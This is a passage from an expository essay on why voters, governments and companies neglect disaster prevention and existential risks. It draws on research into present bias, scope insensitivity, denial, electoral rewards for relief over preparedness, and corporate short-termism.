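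Money is an awkward test of impatience because people can spend it long after they receive it, and well-off participants may find waiting easy. Cheung, Tymula and Wang therefore tested 697 low-income Chinese high school students with both money and food. When the students chose on the sooner date itself rather than in advance, they took 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food that day.

Present bias is real, but these experiments mostly concern days and weeks. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes choices between $6 in a week and a smaller sum, x, now. It calculates the yearly discount rate as (6/x)⁵² − 1, so someone who would accept $5.50 now is discounting at about 9,100 per cent a year. Nobody plans for retirement at that rate, so such choices are poor evidence of how people compare 2040 with 2090.

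The factor β also applies only once, however distant the benefit. If β is 0.75, a measure paid for now must return at least $1.33 per dollar to seem worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's package returned $1.60 per dollar even under their cautious assumptions, so a present-biased society would still pay for it if it couldn't postpone the decision.

Usually, though, the choice can wait. Suppose a disease laboratory costs $300 million. Paying next year feels like paying only $225 million today, a saving of $75 million. People will delay unless they would lose more than $100 million in benefits from a year without the laboratory, and next year they will face the same temptation. Hume described this weakness, and people who have it should be happy to pass a law now that makes them start paying in two years. Climate targets for 2050, with few measures for this year, fit that pattern. When a government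 doesn't promise to start later, present bias is an unlikely explanation.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People might also neglect existential risks because they don't respond much to numbers. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale, or scope.

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon commissioned after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to examine the kind of survey that officials might use to put a price on the damage. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median offer was $25 in every group. The average offer per bird therefore fell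 from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

Individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so a comparison between groups of fewer than 300 people could easily miss a modest difference. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least twice as many people to confirm the difference they saw.

Exxon stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had no influence on the design. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found several faults in the study. The questionnaire described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which makes the groups sound nearly alike. With the most extreme answers removed, offers did rise, by about $8.50 for each extra percentage point of birds saved, on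 a base of $47. Carson also listed more than 30 studies in which people asked about a larger good offered significantly more than a separate group asked about a smaller one. He blamed most failures to find this difference on small samples, poor survey design, and interviews in malls or by telephone that didn't hold people's attention.

A later review of 111 studies is less reassuring. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) found that 54 per cent of the studies failed the test of whether people offer more money for more of the good. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent in studies up to 2001 to 59 per cent in later ones, so better methods don't seem to have solved the problem.

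Even a study that passes may show only a weak response. Economists measure it as an elasticity, which is 1 if offers rise in proportion to the good. At an elasticity of 0.2, people offer only 2.5 times as much money for a good that is a hundred times larger. Of the 21 studies that Burrows and colleagues could analyse this way, twelve had elasticities below 0.2 and only three had elasticities above 0.5. The average offers in the bird study imply an elasticity of about 0.02.

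People respond to scale, but usually much less than proportionally. This is partly sensible, because nobody can multiply their spending by a hundred and large promises are harder to believe. Carson mentions a survey in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving three-quarters of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Voters may likewise doubt that a programme would halve the risk of human extinction.

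Carson also concedes that in some early surveys on food safety, people's responses varied little with the size of the risk reduction. These surveys are more relevant to existential risk than the bird example, because preventing an existential catastrophe usually means reducing a small probability.

One proposed explanation is that people value some things by feeling and others by calculation. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argued that people who go by feeling respond to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is. A picture of one endangered panda may move them about as much as a picture of four. *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one replication, with a mixed outcome. The replication supported the idea in an experiment on music books and cash, but the effect explained only about 1 per cent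 of the variation in people's answers.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

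In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Most thought that humanity should try to prevent it. But when asked to compare no catastrophe, one that killed 80 per cent of people and one that killed everyone, just under a quarter thought that the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from no deaths to 80 per cent.

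Someone who counts only the people killed should give the majority's answer, because the first step kills four times as many as the second. So that answer reflects a disagreement about what matters, or a failure to think about the future at all, and doesn't show that people are bad with numbers.

Participants' answers changed with the scenario the researchers described. When it involved zebras instead of humans, around 44 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, perhaps because people are used to thinking of animals as species. The share was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so that there were no immediate deaths to consider. When participants read that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters found extinction uniquely bad. Many people apparently care about the long-term future once someone describes it, but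 do not think of it unprompted.

Failing to think about the long-term future matters mainly for measures such as refuges, because anyone would consider a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people terrible.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006 for the idea that concern about one danger reduces concern about others. According to the Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, the idea gained attention after the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropocene's *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic?* (2021) reports that more people doubted that climate change was real or severe after that crash. If worry is limited, people will worry about the latest emergency at the expense of dangers that never seem urgent.

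COVID-19 was a much better test, because it gave almost everyone a new worry within a few weeks. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

Researchers in Britain found much the same over 14 months. The Psychologist, a magazine, reports that participants' concern about climate change held up, while a search of about 124 million British tweets showed people writing about it less.

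Limited attention could still do harm. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so a government could shelve a measure that the public continued to support. The pandemic studies concern climate change, which most people had heard about for decades. People might more easily lose interest in a danger that few worried about to begin with, such as an engineered pathogen.

### Knowing and not acting

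Strictly speaking, denial is different from failing to notice a danger. The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three forms of denial: refusing to believe a fact, reinterpreting it as harmless, and accepting it while ignoring its implications. He called the last implicatory denial.

In *Living in Denial* (2011), Kari Norgaard described a Norwegian town where people did little about global warming. She spent the winter of 2000–01 in the town, which she called Bygdaby. Snow came unusually late, the ski slopes depended on artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. The residents were well informed, and many linked the weather to global warming, but they rarely raised the subject with politicians or changed how they lived.

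Norgaard argued that ignorance and selfishness could not explain this. People told her that climate change made them feel guilty, afraid and helpless, especially because Norway had grown rich on oil. They steered conversations away from it, made jokes, or pointed out that Norway was small and that America emitted far more. She concluded that the townspeople maintained their denial together, through shared norms about what was acceptable to discuss.

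Norgaard's interviews are good evidence that people avoid the topic of climate change, but weaker evidence that avoidance is why nobody acted. A resident who faced the facts might still do nothing, knowing that one household makes no measurable difference to the climate. Norgaard also studied a single community and had no comparison with a place where people talked freely. Norway had taxed carbon dioxide emissions since 1991, which suggests that a country can act while its citizens avoid the subject in conversation.

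In the 1980s, Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski proposed a deeper cause, known as terror management theory. They started from the idea that people could not function if they constantly felt the certainty of death. According to the theory, people who are reminded of death defend themselves by holding more tightly to their culture's values. In a 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. Those who had written about death preferred the patriotic writer by a wider margin.

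A 2010 review of 277 such experiments reported a moderate effect on average. But when Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the 1994 experiment in *Many Labs 4* (2022), with 17 laboratories and about 1,550 participants, they found no effect. Neither the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers nor those that worked without it reproduced the result. Defenders of the theory had objected to how an earlier version of the analysis handled small samples.

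This was a large test of a classic result, run with help from the researchers who first reported it, though one failed replication does not refute every experiment in the field. Even the original finding falls far short of showing that people ignore extinction because it frightens them. It concerned preference for a patriotic essay, not opposition to a vaccine programme, and a frightened person might just as well demand protection.

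### Willing, but doubtful of everyone else

The largest survey of public support for climate action suggests that most people care about global warming. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk (2024) reported answers from nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

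Respondents also guessed what share of people in their country would be willing to give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, which is 26 percentage points too low. People underestimated the share in all 125 countries.

That mistake can make people behave as if they were indifferent. Imagine a country where 69 per cent of people would contribute, but only if they expected at least half the population to join them. If everyone thinks the figure is 43 per cent, nobody contributes. Each person then sees nobody contributing and concludes that the others don't care. People in Norgaard's quiet town would get the same impression, because neighbours who never mention a worry give them no reason to suspect it.

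If this is right, correcting the mistake should make people more willing to act. The same four economists tested this in the United States by letting people divide money between themselves and a climate charity. People who first learned how many other Americans were trying to fight global warming gave somewhat more, so better information helps but doesn't remove the problem.

The 69 per cent said they would give the money, but they didn't have to pay it. People may want to seem generous to an interviewer, and their answers about climate change are weak evidence of what they would give to prevent engineered pathogens or AI disasters. Voters can also endorse prevention in a survey and then reward politicians mainly for disaster relief. But 1 per cent of income is much more than many safeguards would cost. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, less than 0.2 per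 cent of US output. Even if most of the people who said yes would give several times less than they promised, their contributions would cover it.

### When doubt is reasonable

Someone who does nothing about a danger may simply have concluded that it is small. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, provided a rare chance to examine such doubt in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 80 experts, many of them specialists in the dangers concerned, and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks up to the year 2100. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. These were the median estimates:

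| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| A catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |

Participants read one another's reasons, argued for months and could win money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts, but the two groups' views barely converged.

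It is hard to call the superforecasters' position denial. A person in denial avoids the subject, or accepts the facts but acts as if they had no implications. The superforecasters studied the arguments, gave reasons for rejecting some of them, and made numerical forecasts that others could check. People can also hold a false belief without being in denial themselves, for example when companies spread doubt about the science to protect a product.

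It is unclear which group is right. Many specialists chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious, which would push their median up. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, often with many comparable cases. Nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

Low estimates don't necessarily justify doing nothing. A one per cent risk by 2100 is about 0.13 per cent a decade. If Shulman and Thornley's package cut that risk by the same proportion as it does under their preferred inputs, it would still return about $1.40 for each dollar spent. Under the cautious inputs it would lose money. A superforecaster might want a different package, though, because most of the spending is on pathogens, which the superforecasters thought very unlikely to cause extinction. To a superforecaster,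 the case for that spending would rest mainly on the risk of ordinary pandemics.

Participants made the AI estimates before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the estimates are now of historical interest. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer on this question, but the results did not settle the larger disagreement about long-term risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute later compared short-term forecasts with results, participants with better records did not hold noticeably higher or lower estimates of that risk.

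In a smaller project that the institute published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent weeks discussing their differences. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Someone who expects the danger in several centuries can reasonably put off paying for protection, provided they bring the date forward if AI advances faster than they predicted.

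## Do elections punish governments that prevent disasters?

Voters who worry about a danger and say they would pay to reduce it may still give no credit to the politician who reduces it. For example, a mayor might govern a town that floods about once in fifty years. A flood wall would cost each household £100 in extra tax, and the next election is four years away.

1. If the mayor builds the wall, every household pays for it before the election.
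2. The chance of a flood in those four years is about 8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴), so she will probably face voters who have paid for a wall and seen no water.
3. If the river does rise, the wall holds it back. Voters can't see the flooded town they would otherwise have had.
4. If she doesn't build the wall, she can spend the money on something voters notice, and has a 92 per cent chance of reaching the election without a flood.
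5. If a flood comes anyway, she can hand out emergency payments, and the people who receive them know whom to thank.

A mayor who wants only to be re-elected leaves building the wall to her successor, who then faces the same choice. This can happen even if everyone in the town is patient.

### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked for this pattern in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up federal disaster spending in counties across the country over the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They also recorded the damage to property and crops from every event that cost at least $50,000.

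Flood-prone counties differ from others in many ways, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections. They also adjusted for disaster damage, the county's previous vote for the president's party, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the state of the economy.

The president's party did better where relief had been unusually high. An increase from $1 to $10 per person predicted a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

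So voters ignored spending on preparedness rather than punishing it. But voters' indifference is enough to discourage a politician who could win votes by spending the same money elsewhere. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

These are correlations, and presidents don't hand out relief at random. Healy and Malhotra found that counties that had supported the president's party received more of it. But researchers have found similar rewards for relief elsewhere. After the river Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government's generous response raised its vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points, according to Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller. Brazil is a partial exception on preparedness. A study of droughts there found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on preparedness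 as well as relief, though the effect of relief was larger and more reliable.

### How one dollar saves fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They first estimated that a 1 per cent increase in a county's preparedness money over two four-year election cycles reduced damage there by 0.105 per cent in the following cycle. National damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so a 1 per cent increase nationwide would save about $49.4 million. It would cost $6.7 million, which means each extra dollar would save $7.37 in a single cycle.

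A flood wall goes on working after that, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra discounted later savings at 4 per cent a year and assumed wear of 6 per cent a year, which come to 17 and 26 per cent over four years. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth the previous one's divided by 1.17 × 1.26. Adding up all future cycles gives

$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, given the statistical margin of error on the 0.105 per cent. It is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. But it counts only property and crops, and leaves out any lives saved. Even at $3, politicians were passing up a good return.

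### In what sense are voters myopic?

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning that voters are unwilling to spend money before a disaster happens. They found little sign that voters have short memories. If voters did, spending in the year before an election should have won more votes than spending spread over three years, but the effects were similar. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason they don't reward preparedness.

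Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending also went on shared needs. Only 0.4 per cent went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending they received directly.

Preparedness spending was also tiny, at $1.41 per person over the three years before the 1988 election. Even a far-sighted voter choosing a president on the economy, taxes and foreign policy could easily miss it, whereas a family that receives a cheque after a hurricane will notice the money.

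### Why a rational voter might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that voters can discourage useful prevention without making any mistake. In the model, politicians know more than voters about whether prevention is needed. Some politicians are corrupt and profit from prevention projects, useful or not. Voters see the spending but can't tell why a politician chose it.

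Suppose, for example, that 20 in every 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 80 are honest and spend only when it is needed, which is half the time. On average, 20 corrupt politicians and 40 honest ones will spend, so a voter who sees an incumbent spend should raise their estimate of the chance that the incumbent is corrupt from 20 to 33 per cent. An unknown challenger has only a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, so the voter does better to replace the incumbent, even though the project was probably useful.

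Honest politicians can foresee this, and many will hold back. If only 4 of the 40 still spend when they should, the chance that a politician who spends is corrupt rises to 83 per cent (20 of 24). Corrupt politicians may then hold back too, if they value their seats more than the profits. Nobody then spends, and voters keep re-electing incumbents because they have no reason to suspect one more than another. Voters know they are getting too little prevention, but they would still vote out any politician who provided more.

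This is hard to test with spending records, because politicians avoid the spending that voters would punish. In the model, though, better reasoning by voters does not necessarily help. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) finds a related result for an incumbent who will lose office if a disaster strikes. Her policy can serve voters better when they judge her only on what happened than when they also consider what her choice reveals about her competence.

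In Gailmard and Patty's model, a trustworthy way to tell useful projects from waste would help. If voters could check that the town needed its wall, building it would no longer look suspicious.

### What people choose when someone asks them

Election results show which spending voters rewarded, but not which spending they wanted. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. By the paper's figures, the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

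Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not want noticeably more preparedness than others. This was true whether they used respondents' own accounts or records of damage and injuries where respondents lived. The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about 2 percentage points more than the least patient.

Information had a larger effect. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than respondents who had not read this, who gave an average of $44 million. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support from about 63 to 68 on a 100-point scale. This weak response to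 a sevenfold change in price resembles people's weak response to the number of birds saved.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found much stronger support for prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes, less relief or cuts to other programmes. They preferred prevention to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who offered it. Many mentioned prevention without being prompted, and a majority still supported it when presented with arguments for putting relief first.

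Gilens and colleagues also checked their surveys against ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. That is reassuring, although campaigners may propose only measures they expect to win. In 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won easily in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the work would not directly protect.

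California's experts had called the levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the vote came only after Katrina. Public attention can fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but the city had grown complacent before. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of flood protection for New Orleans. It postponed the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

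Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise a new levee, so voters may never hear about it and therefore can't reward it.

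### Will the money do what politicians promise?

Uncertainty about future benefits may be another reason why people want prevention and still vote against paying for it. In an experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people gave less support to policies whose benefits came later. Much of the drop in support came from uncertainty about whether the benefits would arrive at all.

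Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, trace part of that uncertainty to government itself. Officials may waste the money. A later government may also divert it once people have paid the tax, which is the commitment problem from the taxpayer's side. Support for an investment therefore depends on which institution will carry it out and under what rules. In a summary of the work, Jacobs concludes that much American hostility to taxes comes from mistrust of particular institutions, and that taxpayers want "ironclad assurances" about how officials will use the money.

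The lower a project's return, the less distrust it takes to justify a voter in rejecting it. If $1 spent on levees saves $15, a voter should support the spending unless the chance of delivery is below about 7 per cent. On the cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's package returns only $1.60 per dollar, so a voter who gives the government a 60 per cent chance of delivering it should oppose it.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, separated effort from results in an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between imaginary candidates for parliament who had tried different policies with different degrees of success. They rewarded attempts at relief more than attempts at preparedness, but valued preparedness that worked about as much as relief that worked. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly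 seeing it succeed. Corruption, the reason voters doubt prevention in Gailmard and Patty's model, did not seem to explain participants' low expectations of preparedness, so voters can have other reasons for doubt.

The survey and election results are therefore compatible. People can want prevention in general, doubt that a particular project will work, and not know which politician funded the one that did. A ballot measure avoids much of this because voters are told the project and its price and decide on nothing else. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short similarly thought a backlash unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. Of these conditions, voters find it hardest to check whether the spending is wasteful.

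### When the disaster has never happened

Some of these obstacles are smaller for a danger with no precedent. Bechtel and Mannino's results suggest that people don't need to have suffered a disaster to support preparing for it. Gilens and colleagues found that support for preventing both natural and public health disasters was already strong before COVID. Relief would also compete less with prevention for money, since human extinction would leave nobody to receive it.

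Most of these obstacles are greater for existential risks, however. Bechtel and Mannino's respondents were moved by information about a hurricane they remembered, and Anderson and colleagues found that figures for past losses can increase support, but nobody has such figures for an engineered pandemic. Voters who struggle to judge whether a town needs a levee will find it even harder to judge a danger for which specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differ a hundredfold. Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that voters will be most suspicious of spending on such dangers.

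Voters also cannot learn from repeated success the way Hartmann's participants did. If a programme halves a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, a disaster is unlikely in any given year with or without it. Voters could only judge intermediate results, such as whether a vaccine factory can produce a million doses within a month of an order.

Fear of losing office after a disaster also gives politicians little incentive to reduce existential risk. At Ord's average rate of 0.18 per cent a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe during a four-year term is about 0.7 per cent, so a politician who ignores the danger is very unlikely to lose office over it. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be no further elections.

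### Do autocracies plan further ahead?

If elections were the main obstacle, governments that don't face competitive ones should prepare better for disasters. Some might, because a ruler who expects to collect taxes for decades gains from investing in the country, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993. A ruler who expects a coup next year does better to take what he can. Secure autocrats can start long projects. In 1978, China began planting a belt of forest across its north to hold back the desert, a project it planned to finish in 2050.

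Comparisons across more countries are less favourable to autocracies. Matthew Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths. Better rescue and relief could partly explain this. Earthquakes are a better test of prevention, because many deaths depend on whether governments enforced building rules years earlier. Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2011) found higher earthquake mortality in autocracies whose ruling parties were weakly organised. This fits Olson's argument, since an organised party can outlast its leader and so has more reason to care about the next earthquake.

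Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate change, but found no clear effect of democracy on emissions.

Autocrats also have trouble learning about dangers, because subordinates fear delivering bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported inflated harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. But famines are visible and quick, which makes them the kind of disaster voters are most likely to punish a government for.

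China's government faces no competitive elections, and its response to COVID had both strengths and failures. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease. The government then imposed controls that few democracies would have accepted, and it kept reported deaths very low for almost three years. But when it abandoned those controls in December 2022, only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government had plenty of time to prepare, but it still left the people at greatest risk poorly protected.

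## Do investors and companies look only to the near term?

Shareholders can profit from a distant benefit without waiting for it. If investors learn that a company has started a good project that will pay off in twenty years, its share price should rise at once. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* therefore concludes that even traders who hold shares very briefly gain from long-term investment. They can do so through the chain of resales that Pigou described, and a stock exchange makes each sale easy.

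The chain works only if investors find out about the project. Shareholders can't see much of what a company spends on its future, just as voters can't see the flood that a wall prevented.

### How rational investors can make managers short-sighted

Stein (1989) modelled this gap in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. A manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by giving loyal customers less attention or charging prices that will drive some of them away. Outsiders see the higher earnings but not how the manager produced them.

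1. Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones, so higher earnings raise the share price.
2. A manager who cares about today's share price therefore cuts some hidden investment.
3. Investors expect this and mark the earnings down by the amount they think the cut added.
4. If the manager stopped cutting, investors would still mark the earnings down, and the shares would sell for less than they were worth. So the manager keeps cutting.

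Investors are not fooled by inflated earnings, but the company still loses good investments. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Investors and managers would do better if managers left earnings alone and investors trusted the figures, but a manager whose investors trusted the figures would gain by inflating them.

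The manager goes on cutting until the next investment to be cut would have returned a yearly rate H, where

1 + H = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the investors' discount rate, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that will be sold at today's price, and α is the weight investors give this year's earnings in forecasting later ones. If π is zero, H equals r, and the manager makes every worthwhile investment. If r is 10 per cent, π is 5 per cent and α is 0.2, H is 27 per cent. The manager then rejects hidden investments that return 20 or 25 per cent, although shareholders would gain from any that return more than 10 per cent.

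The economist Michael Jensen argued that managers who care about share prices will avoid short-sighted decisions, because they can't mislead investors. In Stein's model, managers who care more about the current share price make more short-sighted decisions.

Stein expects managers to protect investments that outsiders can easily identify, such as a new factory. Safety testing, staff training and maintenance are much harder to tell apart from ordinary running costs, so managers are likely to cut such precautions.

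### What finance executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 executives, mostly chief financial officers, what they would do if their company seemed about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

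The executives also considered a project that would return 16 per cent, at a company whose capital cost 12 per cent. The average chance of going ahead was 80 per cent if the project would leave earnings exactly where analysts had forecast them, and 59 per cent if it would push earnings ten cents a share below the forecast.

The survey's best-known result is that 78 per cent of respondents would give up some value to make earnings smoother from year to year, though 52 per cent would make only a small sacrifice, 24 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a large one. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), the same three economists claimed that companies destroy more value pursuing earnings targets than recent high-profile frauds had, but answers like "small" and "moderate" are a weak basis for that comparison.

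Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they have done. But few people would falsely admit that they are willing to waste their shareholders' money.

The 46 executives from private companies gave much the same answers. Eighty-six per cent would cut discretionary spending, and 59 per cent would delay a project. One of their finance chiefs explained that uneven earnings make the bank nervous. So the pressure can't come only from the stock market, and may come from anyone who has to judge a company from outside.

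### Do listed companies invest less?

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) paired listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. Each year the private companies increased their fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, by an average of 6.8 per cent of total assets, compared with 3.7 per cent for the listed companies.

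Private companies also responded more to investment opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2 per cent of assets, compared with 0.3 per cent for listed companies.

Two further results point towards Stein's explanation rather than the possibility that private companies were wasting money. The difference in responsiveness disappeared in industries where share prices hardly reacted to earnings news, where managers would have least to gain from inflating earnings. Asker and colleagues also followed companies that listed their shares without raising new money. These companies invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards.

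The comparison assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure, but the answers Graham and colleagues received from private executives cast some doubt on that. It also leaves out research and development, because the data on private companies didn't report it separately. Most of the listed companies in the matched sample were small, and the largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private ones did. A company that could cause a global catastrophe might well be in that top tenth, so the overall result may not apply to such companies.

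### Forty years of warnings

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, argues that if American companies had neglected the future for decades, the damage should have appeared by now. Critics have complained about corporate short-termism for at least forty years, and profits have not declined in that time. Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard were already making this criticism in the early 1980s, according to an article published by Chicago Booth, the business school where Kaplan teaches.

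Kaplan also looked at venture capital and private equity funds, which can wait years for a return. If listed companies were passing up many good long-term projects, these funds should have made very large profits by taking them on, but he found little sign that they had.

Critics in the 1980s often cited Japan as a patient alternative. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. Japan's economy then stagnated in the 1990s. There were other reasons for that, but patience didn't guarantee success.

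Kaplan's test can detect severe short-termism better than moderate short-termism. Suppose a company with profits of $100 million cuts $10 million of hidden investment every year, and each cut loses it $12 million the following year. From the second year on, its reported profits are only $2 million a year lower than they would be without the cuts. Growing markets or weaker competition could easily hide that difference. Profits also leave out harm to others, so a company could pass the test even if it poisoned a river for forty years.

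Investors have paid high prices for shares in companies without profits, which is further evidence that the market is not generally short-sighted. Amazon listed in 1997 and made its first full-year profit in 2003. Tesla listed in 2010 and made its first in 2020. Investors who cared only about the next few quarters would have had no reason to buy either stock.

Stein's model can accommodate such companies. Investors learn little from this year's losses about a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-technology start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." For such a start-up, α is close to zero, so the manager gains less by cutting, and H falls from 27 to 16 per cent if the other numbers stay the same. At a mature company where α is 0.5, H is 45 per cent.

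### Paying for rent a century from now

House prices provide a rare measure of how much people will pay for benefits that begin after their own deaths. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers purchase a home permanently, as a freehold, and others for a fixed period, as a leasehold. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) compared the prices of the two in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical 100-year leasehold is what buyers will pay today to own the home after the 100 years are up.

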